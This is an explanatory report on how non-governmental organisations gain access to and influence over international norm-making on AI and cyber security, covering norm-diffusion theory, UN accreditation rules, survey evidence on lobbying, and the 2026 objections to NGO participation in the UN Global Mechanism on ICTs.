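# How Non-Governmental Organisations Influence International Norms on AI and Cyber Security

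## How international norms are made and how NGOs get in

International norms on artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber security are shared expectations about how states and companies should behave when they build, sell or use these technologies. For example, states broadly expect one another not to launch cyber attacks on hospitals or power grids in peacetime. Governments work out most of these norms at summits and in negotiations at the United Nations (UN) and other international organisations, with help from expert panels. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) try to shape the results. NGOs are non-profit bodies independent of governments, including campaign groups, research institutes and professional associations. They compete for attention with companies, universities and the technical bodies that run parts of the internet. The UN calls all of these groups "stakeholders", meaning participants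 that are not states or intergovernmental bodies.

A norm may or may not be legally binding. Governments have put most of their agreements on AI into soft law, meaning declarations, principles and similar texts that have political weight but no legal force. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) describes the international response to AI as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". For governments, soft law usually takes less time to agree than a treaty, restricts them less and lets them change course if the technology changes. The drawback for NGOs is that a government can ignore a declaration without breaking the law. Chesterman also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. A small number of private companies decide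 what the most advanced AI systems can do and when to release them, so an NGO that persuades every government in a negotiation may still need to persuade those companies.

### How a norm takes hold

The best-known account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because norms concern what is appropriate, people disapprove when someone breaks one, and a government that does so tends to explain itself. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American officials who kept justifying the use of land mines in Korea, which they would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines.

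On this account, norms pass through three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about how others ought to behave try to persuade a critical number of states. If they succeed, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. More states then adopt the norm largely because others have, under pressure to conform and out of concern for their standing. In the last stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

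Women's suffrage began as a campaign demand and became a norm that few people now debate. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls in the United States in 1848 and founded an international suffrage association in 1904. By 1930 twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no domestic pressure.

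Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third threshold tentatively, and they concede that scholars could not explain why norms tip or predict when. They also think that counting states is not enough, because some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For land mines, these were the countries that made or used mines. By that test, the United States and China matter more to a norm on advanced AI than dozens of countries with no AI industry. Petrova, however, found that the norms behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm take off when NGOs and leading states are pushing it. It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI, because a mine ban clears mines from the countries that join it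 whatever the others do, while a rule on testing advanced AI models does little if the countries where companies build them stay out.

NGOs do most of their work in the first stage, and most norms on AI are still there. NGOs can rarely coerce powerful states, but they can supply information, name and describe a problem in terms that others adopt, and reach influential journalists and officials. They eventually need governments to endorse the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that, in most cases, the norm must also become part of specific international rules or organisations before it can spread widely. NGOs therefore pay close attention to texts and the people who draft them.

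### Who writes the text and who decides

States have the final say in nearly every forum. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI agreements across the G7, the UN and several other bodies, and found that governments had the decisive voice at each step, from setting the agenda to implementing the agreements. Other participants were typically consulted informally at an early stage. How early they were consulted, and what they could still change, varied by forum.

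The government hosting a summit chooses the theme, invites the guests and negotiates a draft declaration with other governments in advance. More than 2,000 delegates came to The Hague in 2023 for the first summit on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before they arrived. South Korea, which hosted the second summit in 2024, drafted that year's text after consulting governments region by region. Each government then decides whether to endorse the declaration, and one that declines does not prevent the others from endorsing it. NGOs have the best chance of influencing the text during the months of preparation, because an idea first raised at the summit is probably too late for that year's declaration.

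Intergovernmental negotiations leave the text open for longer, often for years. A chair, normally a diplomat chosen by the participating states, produces successive drafts with the help of a secretariat, and delegates propose changes. The states then adopt the text by a vote or by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. The consensus rule lets one determined state block a text or bargain hard over its wording. Even a long negotiation may give outsiders only limited access. When UN members negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that covers AI among other topics, they took written comments from stakeholders and held thematic discussions with companies and experts. Natorski describes how they kept the bargaining in a separate stream, where outsiders received updates and could exchange views on the drafts. Governments were still negotiating amendments on the day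 they adopted the wider package that included the compact.

The appointed members of an expert panel write its text, usually in a personal capacity, so a member who works for an NGO or a ministry does not formally speak for that employer. Some panels assess evidence. Their members decide what the report says, and governments later decide what, if anything, to do about it. Other panels propose norms, and governments then negotiate the members' draft. For example, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked an advisory group of experts for a preliminary draft of its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Member states then negotiated the text and adopted it in 2021. A panel's text is easiest to change while members are writing and reviewers are sending comments. The mandate, which sets out what the panel may examine, is normally fixed before this work starts.

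Early input has an advantage in all three settings, and some evidence for this comes from climate policy. In *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors in the Post-Kyoto Protocol Climate*, Rietig (2011) studied the UN climate talks of 2009 through interviews with 21 government representatives and 13 academics, a survey and first-hand observation. Rietig concluded that academics had most influence when they reached a government before it had formed its national position. The finding covers only one group in one set of talks, but the likely reason applies more widely. Once several ministries have agreed on a position, their delegate has little room to depart from it.

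### The ways in

Every formal process has modalities, the rules that decide who may attend and what they may do there. NGOs use the openings that these rules allow and, where the rules keep them out, go round them. The main routes are these:

- Consultative status: the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) gives an NGO standing accreditation, which opens a wide range of UN meetings.
- Accreditation under a no-objection procedure: an NGO applies to one particular process and gets in unless a member state objects.
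- Observer seats: an international body lets an organisation sit in its meetings, and sometimes speak, without a vote.
- Host invitation: the government organising a summit chooses which NGOs to invite.
- Written consultation: drafters publish questions or a draft and collect comments by a deadline.
- A place on a national delegation: a government takes an NGO's expert along as an adviser, who may then be able to enter closed sessions and read the draft.
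- Membership or review of an expert panel: the NGO's specialist writes part of the report or comments on it before publication.
- Side events and private briefings: the NGO holds its own meeting next to the official one, or sees delegates in private to explain a problem and hand over wording.
- Outside campaigning: demonstrations, petitions and press coverage put pressure on governments at home, which may then change their delegates' instructions.
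- Signing the final text: the organisers invite NGOs to endorse a finished document, which gives them a public role in it and usually no say over the wording.

Consultative status rests on Article 71 of the UN Charter. The current rules are in ECOSOC's 1996 resolution *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations*, which divides organisations into three classes. General status is for large bodies whose work spans most of the Council's fields and many countries. Special status is for those with recognised competence in a few fields. The Roster lists other organisations that may occasionally be useful. NGOs with general or special status may send observers to the public meetings of the Council and its subsidiary bodies, while those on the Roster may attend when the subject is within their field. Organisations with general status can also propose agenda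 items. The UN will circulate written statements to the Council in full if they are no longer than 2,000 words for organisations with general status, or 500 words for those with special status.

NGOs with this status are also generally accredited, on request, to the large conferences that the UN convenes. Under the same resolution, their participation "does not entail a negotiating role", but they may address the meeting briefly if the chair and the body concerned agree.

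The United Nations (2025) put the number of NGOs with consultative status at nearly 6,500, with about 1,000 more applying each year. A committee of 19 states examines the applications and makes recommendations to ECOSOC. In its resumed session of 2026, the committee approved 90 of the 463 applications before it, according to *UN NGO Committee resumed session*, a report by the International Service for Human Rights, itself an NGO. It approved 71 of the 102 new applications, but only 19 of the 361 it had put off at earlier sessions.

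A member state can delay an application until the next session by asking for another budget or another list of partners. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee* recounts that the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years while India kept asking questions. ISHR counted that China, India and Pakistan asked more than half of the questions in the resumed session of 2026. The United States also uses the practice. At a session in May 2025, its delegate delayed several Chinese organisations by asking for lists of their funders, and China's delegate complained that one unnamed member was politicising the process. Groups that work on digital issues face the same delays. At that session, the committee recommended status for a Brazilian data-privacy association but postponed the Internet Freedom Foundation's application because Pakistan wanted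 details of one project. NGOs can also lose their status after gaining it. In January 2026, CIVICUS Lens reports, 11 of the committee's 19 members voted to recommend that ECOSOC revoke one NGO's status and suspend another's for a year.

An NGO without consultative status can still apply to take part in a single process. Under ECOSOC's rules for UN conferences, the secretariat checks the applicant's competence, member states have 14 days to comment, the NGO may reply, and the committee preparing the conference decides. States have written a simpler but stricter procedure, known as the no-objection procedure, into the modalities of many later processes. The secretariat circulates a list of applicants, and any organisation to which no state objects by the deadline can take part. One objection can be enough to keep an organisation out, and the rules do not always require the objecting state to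 give reasons. States have objected freely in the UN talks on cyberspace.

An expert on a national delegation can get round many of these barriers. Rietig treats this as the clearest case of becoming an insider, because the adviser may attend informal negotiations, see the text and talk to the people who decide. The adviser also loses some independence, because a member of a delegation can hardly attack its position in public. Advocacy groups that want to keep that freedom often stay outside and work through the media. Some combine the two approaches, with one organisation advising delegates while its allies demonstrate in the street.

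### Access and influence

Access is the chance to attend, speak, submit text or meet the drafters. Influence is a change in the outcome that would not have happened without the actor. Access does not guarantee influence. Over 30,000 people took part in the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, some 20,000 of them from civil society, but heads of state discarded the text that their diplomats had spent the year preparing, and a small group of states drafted the Copenhagen Accord in its place. An organisation with good contacts can sometimes have influence without being accredited, but most of the routes above have little effect unless a drafter is willing to listen.

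Scholars of environmental politics have thought hardest about how to tell the two apart. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) hold that NGOs have influence when they intentionally pass on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. Their later work, on which Rietig builds, adds a comparison with what would have happened without the NGOs. It also grades influence as low if an NGO took part but changed nothing, medium if it shaped the negotiating process, for instance by getting an issue onto the agenda, and high if it also affected the outcome.

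Comparing what happened with an imagined alternative is the hard part. The usual method is process tracing, which means following a proposal step by step from its origin to the final text. Researchers ask what the NGO requested before the text existed, how the request reached the drafters, whether it appears in the text, and whether some state would have secured it anyway.

Texts are public and easy to compare, but the third question alone cannot establish influence, because two texts can match without one having shaped the other. Suppose a government is preparing a summit declaration on AI in hospitals. In January its officials copy into their first draft a domestic rule that hospitals must report serious AI errors within thirty days. In March an NGO publishes a paper calling for the same rule, which its researcher found in the same domestic law. The declaration comes out in September with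 the thirty-day rule, and the NGO tells its donors that it won. The texts match because both drew on that law, and the declaration would have read the same without the NGO.

Suppose the final text is the same but its history is different. The January draft has no deadline. The NGO sends its paper to a delegate in April, and in May she proposes a thirty-day deadline and cites the paper. The host, which had resisted any deadline, accepts the proposal in June. This time the NGO has a good claim to have influenced the text, though a researcher would still want to know whether the delegate's government had already been looking for a deadline.

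Evidence of this quality is scarce because early drafts often stay confidential, NGOs have reason to exaggerate their part, and governments like to present good ideas as their own. Surveys cover far more organisations than a case study, but they rely largely on NGOs' judgement of their own success. The final text can also understate NGOs' influence, because it does not show the clauses they kept out. Only an earlier draft, or a delegate willing to talk, can show that anyone proposed them.

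## What surveys of NGOs say about when lobbying works

To learn which lobbying tactics usually work, researchers have to compare many organisations, because a case study may follow only one proposal into one text. For *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, the political scientists Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) surveyed 423 NGOs active in five international organisations and interviewed 19 diplomats and UN officials. NGOs with better access to decision-makers rated their own influence higher. Larger staffs and more public campaigning made no reliable difference to these ratings.

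### Trading information for access

Tallberg and colleagues explain influence as the result of an exchange of information for access. Officials who draft international policy are often unsure what a rule would do in practice, who would object to it, and whether states are obeying existing rules, and they rarely have enough staff to find out. NGOs collect much of this information anyway and usually share it for free, but they need access to the people who decide. Officials therefore let in NGOs with useful information.

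Suppose a UN secretariat is drafting guidance on police use of facial recognition. The officials know little about how police in forty countries use the technology, and an NGO with local partners offers to tell them. The NGO wants strict limits, so it writes at length about wrongful arrests and only briefly about the missing children whom the police found. The officials expect some slant. They check what they can and accept the rest, because their own study would cost too much. The guidance is somewhat stricter than it would have been without the NGO.

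The argument comes from research on lobbying in American and European politics. Tallberg and colleagues treat NGOs as interest groups, which officials consult despite knowing they are biased. Earlier writers on advocacy warned that NGOs quickly lose influence once officials find them biased. Tallberg and colleagues tested their account against three others, in which influence comes from money and staff, alliances with other organisations, or public pressure.

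### The results at the UN

The survey ran from December 2011 to July 2012 and began with a random sample of 900 NGOs. Of the 303 that worked with the UN's central bodies, 223 completed a telephone interview. The other 597 worked with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) or with one of three regional organisations (the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States). They received a web survey, which 200 completed. In each NGO, the person who knew most about its work with these bodies rated its impact on policy at the one body it dealt with most, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (extremely high).

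Respondents also said how often they supplied policy expertise and passed on the views and needs of the groups affected. The two answers together give an information score from 0 to 6. An access score runs from 0, for no opportunities to take part, to 3, for many. Tallberg and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how the influence rating changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The table gives the change for each step up a scale. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an estimate so far from zero.

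| Factor and its scale | UN (173 NGOs) | UNEP (55 NGOs) | Regional organisations (57 NGOs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information (0–6) | 0.38* | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Access (0–3) | 0.52* | 1.09* | 1.28* |
| Staff size (1–7) | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Working with non-profit groups (0–3) | 0.22 | −0.56 | 1.41* |
| Working with for-profit groups (0–3) | 0.38* | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Mobilising the public (0–9) | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.27* |

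If two NGOs at the UN have the same number of staff, supply the same amount of information, and campaign and cooperate equally often, but one has no opportunities for access and the other has many, they are three steps apart on the access scale. Each step adds 0.52 points to the predicted influence rating, so if the first NGO rates its influence at 4, the regression predicts about 5.6 for the second. Information can make a larger difference because its scale has more steps. The predicted rating is about 2.3 points higher for an NGO that very commonly supplies both kinds of information than for one that supplies neither. All six factors together account for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

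NGOs that worked with for-profit groups also rated themselves higher at the UN. This difference shrank slightly, and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level, when Tallberg and colleagues controlled for the stage of policy-making or the issues an NGO worked on. NGOs that took part in formulating policy or in the decision itself rated themselves 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than those that did not, although the result for formulating policy is statistically weak. NGOs that helped carry out or monitor policy had no such advantage. This broadly matches Rietig's finding that academics did best when they reached governments early.

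NGOs that supplied more information also reported more access, which is consistent with the exchange argument. Tallberg and colleagues expected information to be more effective when an NGO also had good access, but they found no evidence that either made the other more effective.

When asked what increases an NGO's impact, 87 per cent of the officials interviewed stressed expertise, knowledge of stakeholders' views and informal contacts. They described public campaigning as common but ineffective. A French diplomat said that an NGO's message "has to be calibrated so that it can fit into the diplomatic process".

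### UNEP and the regional organisations

Access mattered more outside the UN's central bodies. Going from no opportunities for access to many predicts a self-rating 3.3 points higher at UNEP and 3.6 points higher in the three regional organisations. At UNEP, NGOs that supplied more information had more access, but supplying information was not measurably linked to higher ratings beyond that. In the regional organisations, it had no detectable direct or indirect effect. NGOs there that allied with other non-profits rated themselves much higher, while those that more often mobilised the public rated themselves lower. Tallberg and colleagues suspect that NGOs turn to the public when they cannot get heard inside the organisation.

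The samples behind these comparisons are small. After adding controls for issue areas, Tallberg and colleagues had 28 NGOs left for the three regional organisations and 17 factors to estimate. With these controls, the effect of access was no longer significant. The effect of alliances remained significant, but a result from 28 organisations is only suggestive.

Tallberg and colleagues partly explain why information was only weakly linked to NGOs' influence in the regional organisations. NGOs there work more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely, and less on science and technology, where officials need outside expertise. AI and cyber security belong in both groups. On this reasoning, officials should be eager to hear from an NGO that can explain how to test an AI model, but an NGO with equally good evidence about a state's cyber attacks may be unwelcome.

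### How far to trust the ratings

The survey measured each NGO's opinion of its own influence, which may differ from its actual influence, so Tallberg and colleagues checked for bias in four ways. NGOs that depend on membership fees have a reason to overstate their influence, but their average rating did not differ significantly from that of other NGOs. For-profit groups have a reason to understate theirs, but their average did not differ significantly either. The officials gave no sign that they saw any of these types as more influential than the others. Earlier studies of the Danish parliament and the US Congress had also found that lobbyists' ratings of their own influence agreed fairly well with other measures.

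The checks make it unlikely that one type of NGO exaggerates much more than another. If all NGOs overrated themselves by the same amount, the comparison between them would still hold. The greater danger is that access leads NGOs to overrate their influence. The same person answered the questions about access and influence in one sitting, and someone who has spent the week meeting diplomats may well feel influential. None of the four checks deals with this, because the officials spoke about NGOs in general and did not score the organisations in the sample, and a lobbyist in a national parliament can usually see more easily whether a bill has changed.

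Influence may also lead to access, since officials may invite an NGO more often if its earlier advice proved useful. An exceptionally good director might help an NGO gain both. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these possibilities, and a regression can adjust only for factors the researchers measured.

The survey also does not show that money is unimportant, because every NGO in the sample was already active in an international organisation or had declared an interest in one, and about half of the NGOs that did not complete the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to do so. The sample also included business associations and other for-profit groups, because Tallberg and colleagues define NGOs more broadly than this report does. About 16 per cent of the groups at the UN were profit-oriented.

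The survey is now fourteen years old and did not single out any forum on AI or cyber security. Competition for officials' attention has grown since then. The number of NGOs with consultative status at the UN rose from more than 4,000 in 2015 to nearly 6,500 in 2025. Being able to attend meetings may therefore help an NGO less than it did in 2012.

### Why NGOs campaign if it does not seem to work

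In a companion study, *Advocacy Strategies in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg asked how NGOs at the UN choose their tactics. They used the same telephone survey of 303 NGOs, so the study is not independent evidence. They distinguish inside lobbying, which means dealing directly with decision-makers, from outside lobbying, which means pressuring them through public opinion. About 70 per cent of the NGOs commonly used at least one tactic of each kind.

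Only half of the NGOs said they often tried to influence UN policy. More often went to the UN to collect information (75 per cent) or to make their organisation more visible (62 per cent). Among NGOs that did not depend on membership fees, the more often an NGO sought influence, the more it leaned towards inside lobbying. Dellmuth and Tallberg found no such pattern among NGOs that depended on fees. They argue that members can see a protest or a newspaper article but not a private meeting with a diplomat, and are more likely to renew if they see their organisation at work.

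This weakens the case against public campaigning. If many campaigns exist partly to keep members, their failure to raise influence ratings is weak evidence about a campaign that aims at one decision. The survey would also miss some successes. A campaign may work through a government at home without anyone at the UN noticing the link. And if ten NGOs campaign for a clause that also benefits ninety others, comparing the ten with the ninety will show little difference.

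### Who opens the door, and why

Access had the most consistent effect in the survey, so it matters why some organisations grant more of it than others. The main evidence is TRANSACCESS, a dataset that Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*. It covers 298 bodies of 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 and records their formal rules on access for NGOs, companies and other private actors, including who gets access and what it allows them to do. On average, access widened slowly for decades and then quickly in the 1990s, but some bodies remained closed. Qasasfeh (2026) has since applied the same coding scheme to 23 African organisations and extended it to 2020.

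*The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013), by the team behind the dataset, develops at length an explanation close to the exchange argument. International organisations let outsiders in when they need help with demanding tasks. Member states still have to agree, and in *Allies of Convenience* (2023) the political scientist McWard argues that the United States, the most powerful of them, supports NGOs' demands for access when it is at odds with an organisation's other members. In McWard's account, the NGOs bring more competing preferences, which dilute the influence of rival states and give American officials more chances to intervene. McWard calls this an alliance of convenience because the NGOs act independently and sometimes oppose American policy.

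One of his examples is the World Trade Organization. In the late 1990s, NGOs wanted to send unsolicited legal briefs to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Most member states opposed this, but the United States supported it, and in 2000 the Appellate Body agreed to consider such briefs.

McWard tested the theory on the TRANSACCESS data, using votes in the UN General Assembly to measure the distance between American preferences and those of each organisation's members. NGOs gained more access as this distance grew, most clearly in bodies that do not take the main decisions, such as courts and agencies that carry out projects. The link was stronger where NGOs had recently protested against the organisation. As a placebo test, he repeated the analysis with two other features of international organisations that had become more common over the same period. Neither showed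 a similar link, so a general growth in international cooperation probably does not explain the result.

In decision-making bodies the link was less than half as strong, and it did not hold in stricter tests. The theory therefore has least support in the bodies where governments bargain over norms. McWard also expects the United States to favour a wide range of NGOs, not only sympathetic ones, but its delegate has recently tried to delay Chinese organisations in the UN's NGO committee. Even so, the theory raises a problem for the survey. If a powerful state lets NGOs in because their presence helps it, the NGOs may credit themselves with changes that the state would have obtained anyway.

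### Newer surveys on AI

Recent surveys of NGOs on AI cover what they want and what hinders their participation, but not how far they have changed an international text. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 40 civil society organisations about what governments should do next. Globethics' *Pathways to inclusion* recommends ways to strengthen civil society's role, based on a survey, focus groups and interviews in Africa, Latin America and Asia. *Beyond Code* (2024), a Geneva Graduate Institute project, studied the barriers NGOs faced in two European negotiations on AI, especially the technical nature of the discussions and the dominance of private companies.

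The most detailed figures come from *AI and Civil Society*, a 2026 report by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. CIVICUS received 293 survey responses from its members. Only 17 per cent said that their organisation tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half did no such work. The survey covered the alliance's members, not the NGOs that attend AI negotiations. Repeating the 2012 analysis for AI would also be hard, since 17 per cent of 293 is about 50 organisations, spread over many countries and forums.

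Respondents to the CIVICUS survey named a lack of money and technical staff among their main obstacles. A Ugandan organisation said it could not afford to attend the main forums on AI, and others mentioned visas, travel costs and the dominance of English. These answers are compatible with Tallberg and colleagues' finding that staff size did not affect influence at the UN, because that study mostly questioned NGOs that already had access, while many of the CIVICUS respondents did not. Money may affect which NGOs reach a negotiation much more than it affects which of them succeed there.

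## UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace

A single government can keep an NGO out of the UN's talks on cyber security, even if the NGO can afford to attend. The talks are about how states should behave when they use information and communications technologies, or ICTs, the UN's term for computers, networks and the services that run on them. Delegates discuss, for example, which targets states should never attack and what a government should do when someone uses its territory to attack another country. Crimes by private hackers fall under a separate UN treaty, which had its own rules on participation. Russia put the subject of state conduct on the UN's agenda in 1998, and governments have since discussed it in three kinds of forum. The first admitted only a few states and the later two admitted all of them, but access for NGOs has grown much less.

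### From closed groups to a permanent forum

From 2004 the main forum was the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small panel of officials that the General Assembly set up six times, the last of which finished in 2021. Its membership grew from 15 countries to 25 and always included the five permanent members of the Security Council (Marconi and Greco, *Regulating Cyberspace*, 2025). The groups met in private, without observers, and published no summaries of their meetings. Their mandate allowed only informal consultations with NGOs and companies. However, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of the teams that deal with cyber attacks, says that some of its members have taken part in the GGE process in a personal capacity since 2012.

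Four of the six groups agreed on substantive reports. The 2015 report contained eleven voluntary norms, which are still the core of what governments have agreed. Under them, a state should:

- cooperate with others to make ICTs more stable and secure;
- consider all the relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of proving who was behind it;
- not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs;
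- exchange information and help other states to prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs;
- respect human rights online, including privacy;
- not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure serving the public;
- protect its own critical infrastructure;
- respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
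- take reasonable steps to keep the ICT supply chain secure and stop malicious tools from spreading;
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies;
- not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use its own teams to attack others.

The next group could not agree on a report. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. A US resolution created a sixth GGE, and a Russian one created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any UN member could join. Russian diplomats presented the OEWG as an alternative to "club agreements" among a few powerful Western countries. Both bodies adopted reports by consensus in 2021. The OEWG was open to every government, but the vast majority of stakeholders could not take part in its formal sessions, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026).

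A second working group ran from 2021 to 2025, and its members disagreed about NGO participation from the start. Few disputed the content of the programme of work, but members failed to adopt it at their first meeting because doing so would have made it harder to reopen the question of who could attend. In April 2022 the chair proposed a compromise. Accredited organisations could attend formal sessions, speak in one dedicated session and send written comments, but any state could still object to an applicant. Mráz and Filipová note that states were only encouraged to use this power judiciously and did not have to give a reason.

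The second group set up a global directory of contact points so that governments can reach one another quickly during an incident. It also set up other measures to build confidence and train officials. Marconi and Greco, writing shortly before the group finished, thought it had largely repeated points from the GGE reports. The group also had to settle what would come next. France and its allies wanted a permanent programme to help states apply the existing norms, while Russia and Iran preferred another working group with an end date. In July 2025 all sides agreed on one permanent forum, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16.

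Global Partners Digital, a British digital-rights NGO, sets out the structure of the UN's Global Mechanism in *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). The mechanism works in five-year cycles, each with two phases of two years and a review conference. Delegates meet for two weeks a year, one for the plenary and one for two thematic groups. The first group deals with specific security threats and the second with capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, laws and institutions they need. Only the plenary takes decisions, and it does so by consensus. At its first session, in July 2026, it adopted a two-year agenda and held a general debate. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, several delegations in the debate described AI as a tool that speeds up attacks and lets less skilled attackers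 carry them out. The mechanism has yet to agree on a new norm.

### How the accreditation rule works

Governments set out the rules for outsiders in an annex to the 2025 report (UN document A/80/257). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office and the forum's secretariat, publishes the rules online. The dates below are for the first round. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, gave them at the July meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

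1. **Application.** The secretariat opens a window once a year, in 2026 from 7 to 30 April. NGOs with ECOSOC consultative status say that they wish to attend. Other organisations must also describe their purpose, programmes and relevant activities.
2. **Objection.** The secretariat sends the applications to all member states, which in 2026 had until noon on 20 May to object. A state that objects tells the chair, and may give the general basis of its objection if it wishes. Applicants that meet no objection have accreditation for the rest of the five-year cycle.
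3. **Consultation.** The chair passes on to all states whatever she has received, and may spend up to three months trying to resolve the objections. López sent her letter on 1 June and approached all eight objecting states.
4. **Debate.** The chair reports to the next plenary, where delegates may exchange views.
5. **Decision.** If there is now consensus, the chair may ask the plenary to accredit some or all of the organisations after all. If there is not, they stay out and she goes on consulting.

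The last step gives the objecting state a second veto, because consensus requires its agreement. López offered the eight governments alternatives, including direct talks with the organisations they had blocked, but none changed its mind. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, point out that an objection needs no support from other states and that the blocked organisation cannot formally appeal.

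Accreditation gives an organisation modest rights. It can attend plenaries and review conferences and speak in a dedicated session. It can also speak after the states in other debates, if time allows and the chair agrees. Its contributions are supposed to be technical and "apolitical". Even without accreditation, any stakeholder may send written comments for the forum's website and join the informal meetings that the chair must hold between sessions.

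The annex mentions accreditation only for plenaries and review conferences. The thematic groups have separate mandates, which provide for "technical experts and other stakeholders" to take part without accreditation. Canada, Britain, Chile and others conclude that a state can keep an NGO out of the plenary but not out of the groups. They argue that the groups are informal and that the UN does not usually require accreditation for informal meetings. Britain recalled that unaccredited organisations had attended and spoken at an informal meeting of the working group in May 2024.

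Iran, China and Cuba disagree. Iran's delegate argued in July that the rules cover the whole forum, and that experts who brief the thematic groups should come only from accredited organisations. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which names two kinds of meeting but not the thematic groups. China's delegate relied less on the wording, and said that governments would have less confidence in the groups' results if the groups followed looser rules, and that the groups could turn into "nothing more than a workshop". Losing governments' confidence is a real risk in a forum that works by consensus, because a government that distrusts how a recommendation was made can refuse to adopt it.

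### The objections of 2022 and 2026

The 2022 compromise let states keep the power to object but encouraged them to use it sparingly. The 2025 annex left that power unchanged and made its use somewhat more transparent. The chair now sends information about objections to every state, whereas before the chair could share a state's reasons only with states that asked. Delegates can also debate objections in plenary. Canada welcomed these improvements in July 2026 but said there were more objections than in any recent UN discussions on cyber security. Britain said that six of the organisations Russia had blocked had been accredited to the working group. Because the power to object had not changed, the increase came from how governments, above all Russia, used it.

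States blocked 50 organisations in 2026, and Russia objected to 43. Speakers disagreed about how many had applied. The Netherlands and Chile put the number at 92 and the European Union (EU) at 70. NAIIS (2026), a Russian NGO that won accreditation, also gives 70, citing the secretariat. The lower figure may leave out NGOs with consultative status, since Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes the no-objection procedure as applying to NGOs without that status. States blocked 54 per cent of applicants if 92 applied, or 71 per cent if 70 did. A speaker for youth organisations later told the plenary that objections had affected "more than 60" entities. That count is uncorroborated and may include some organisations twice because more than one government objected to them.

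López did not name the eight objecting states in her speech. Many delegates named Russia. Estonia said it had objected to one applicant, the Russian company Positive Technologies, on behalf of the EU and its members. Russia complained that Russian NGOs had been turned down too. The United States said it had not objected to anyone.

The blocked organisations included the EU Institute for Security Studies, a cyber law centre at the University of Łódź in Poland, four Italian bodies, and Global Partners Digital. Canada said the plenary had also lost stakeholders from Mexico, Brazil, Peru, Panama, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa.

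### For and against a state-led forum

Russia's delegate replied that every government had agreed to the right to object, and that the same paragraph requires NGOs to be objective and to avoid politics. He said that all the organisations Russia refused had engaged in "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or in propaganda against particular countries. Nicaragua made a similar point about organisations that campaign against certain states. China supported NGO participation in principle, but said that nobody has a right to attend at will and that NGOs must follow the agreed procedure. Cuba thought a balance among participants was more important than their number.

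These replies have a serious case behind them. The forum deals with military and intelligence operations, for which governments are answerable, and governments will have to carry out whatever they agree. If a security company or research institute has publicly accused a state of hacking, that state will naturally regard the accuser as a party to the dispute. Some NGOs agree that states should be in charge. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) describes López's wish to involve NGOs in the thematic groups as "debatable" and, like the Russian government, calls for legally binding rules.

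The EU has accepted part of this case by using the same power. Estonia explained that the Russian security service, the FSB, licenses Positive Technologies' parent group, which has been under EU sanctions since 2023. So both sides think that some organisations' ties or conduct should disqualify them. The EU blocked one company and published its reasons, which does not make its objection fair but does let others dispute it. Russia blocked 43 organisations and, when challenged, gave one general reason for all of them. Poland denied that the Łódź centre had done anything of the kind, and nobody can check who is right without specific evidence.

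Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), issued on 17 July, three days before the plenary, accepts that states may object but argues that objections on this scale turn a safeguard into a general bar on non-governmental participation. Its 37 listed signatories include Microsoft, the Mexican digital-rights group R3D and several law professors. They argued that access to the thematic groups would not make up for this, because comments matter far less once delegates have negotiated the outcome. They asked the objecting governments to give reasons, meet the organisations they had blocked and reconsider, and asked other governments to raise the matter in the plenary and keep the thematic groups open.

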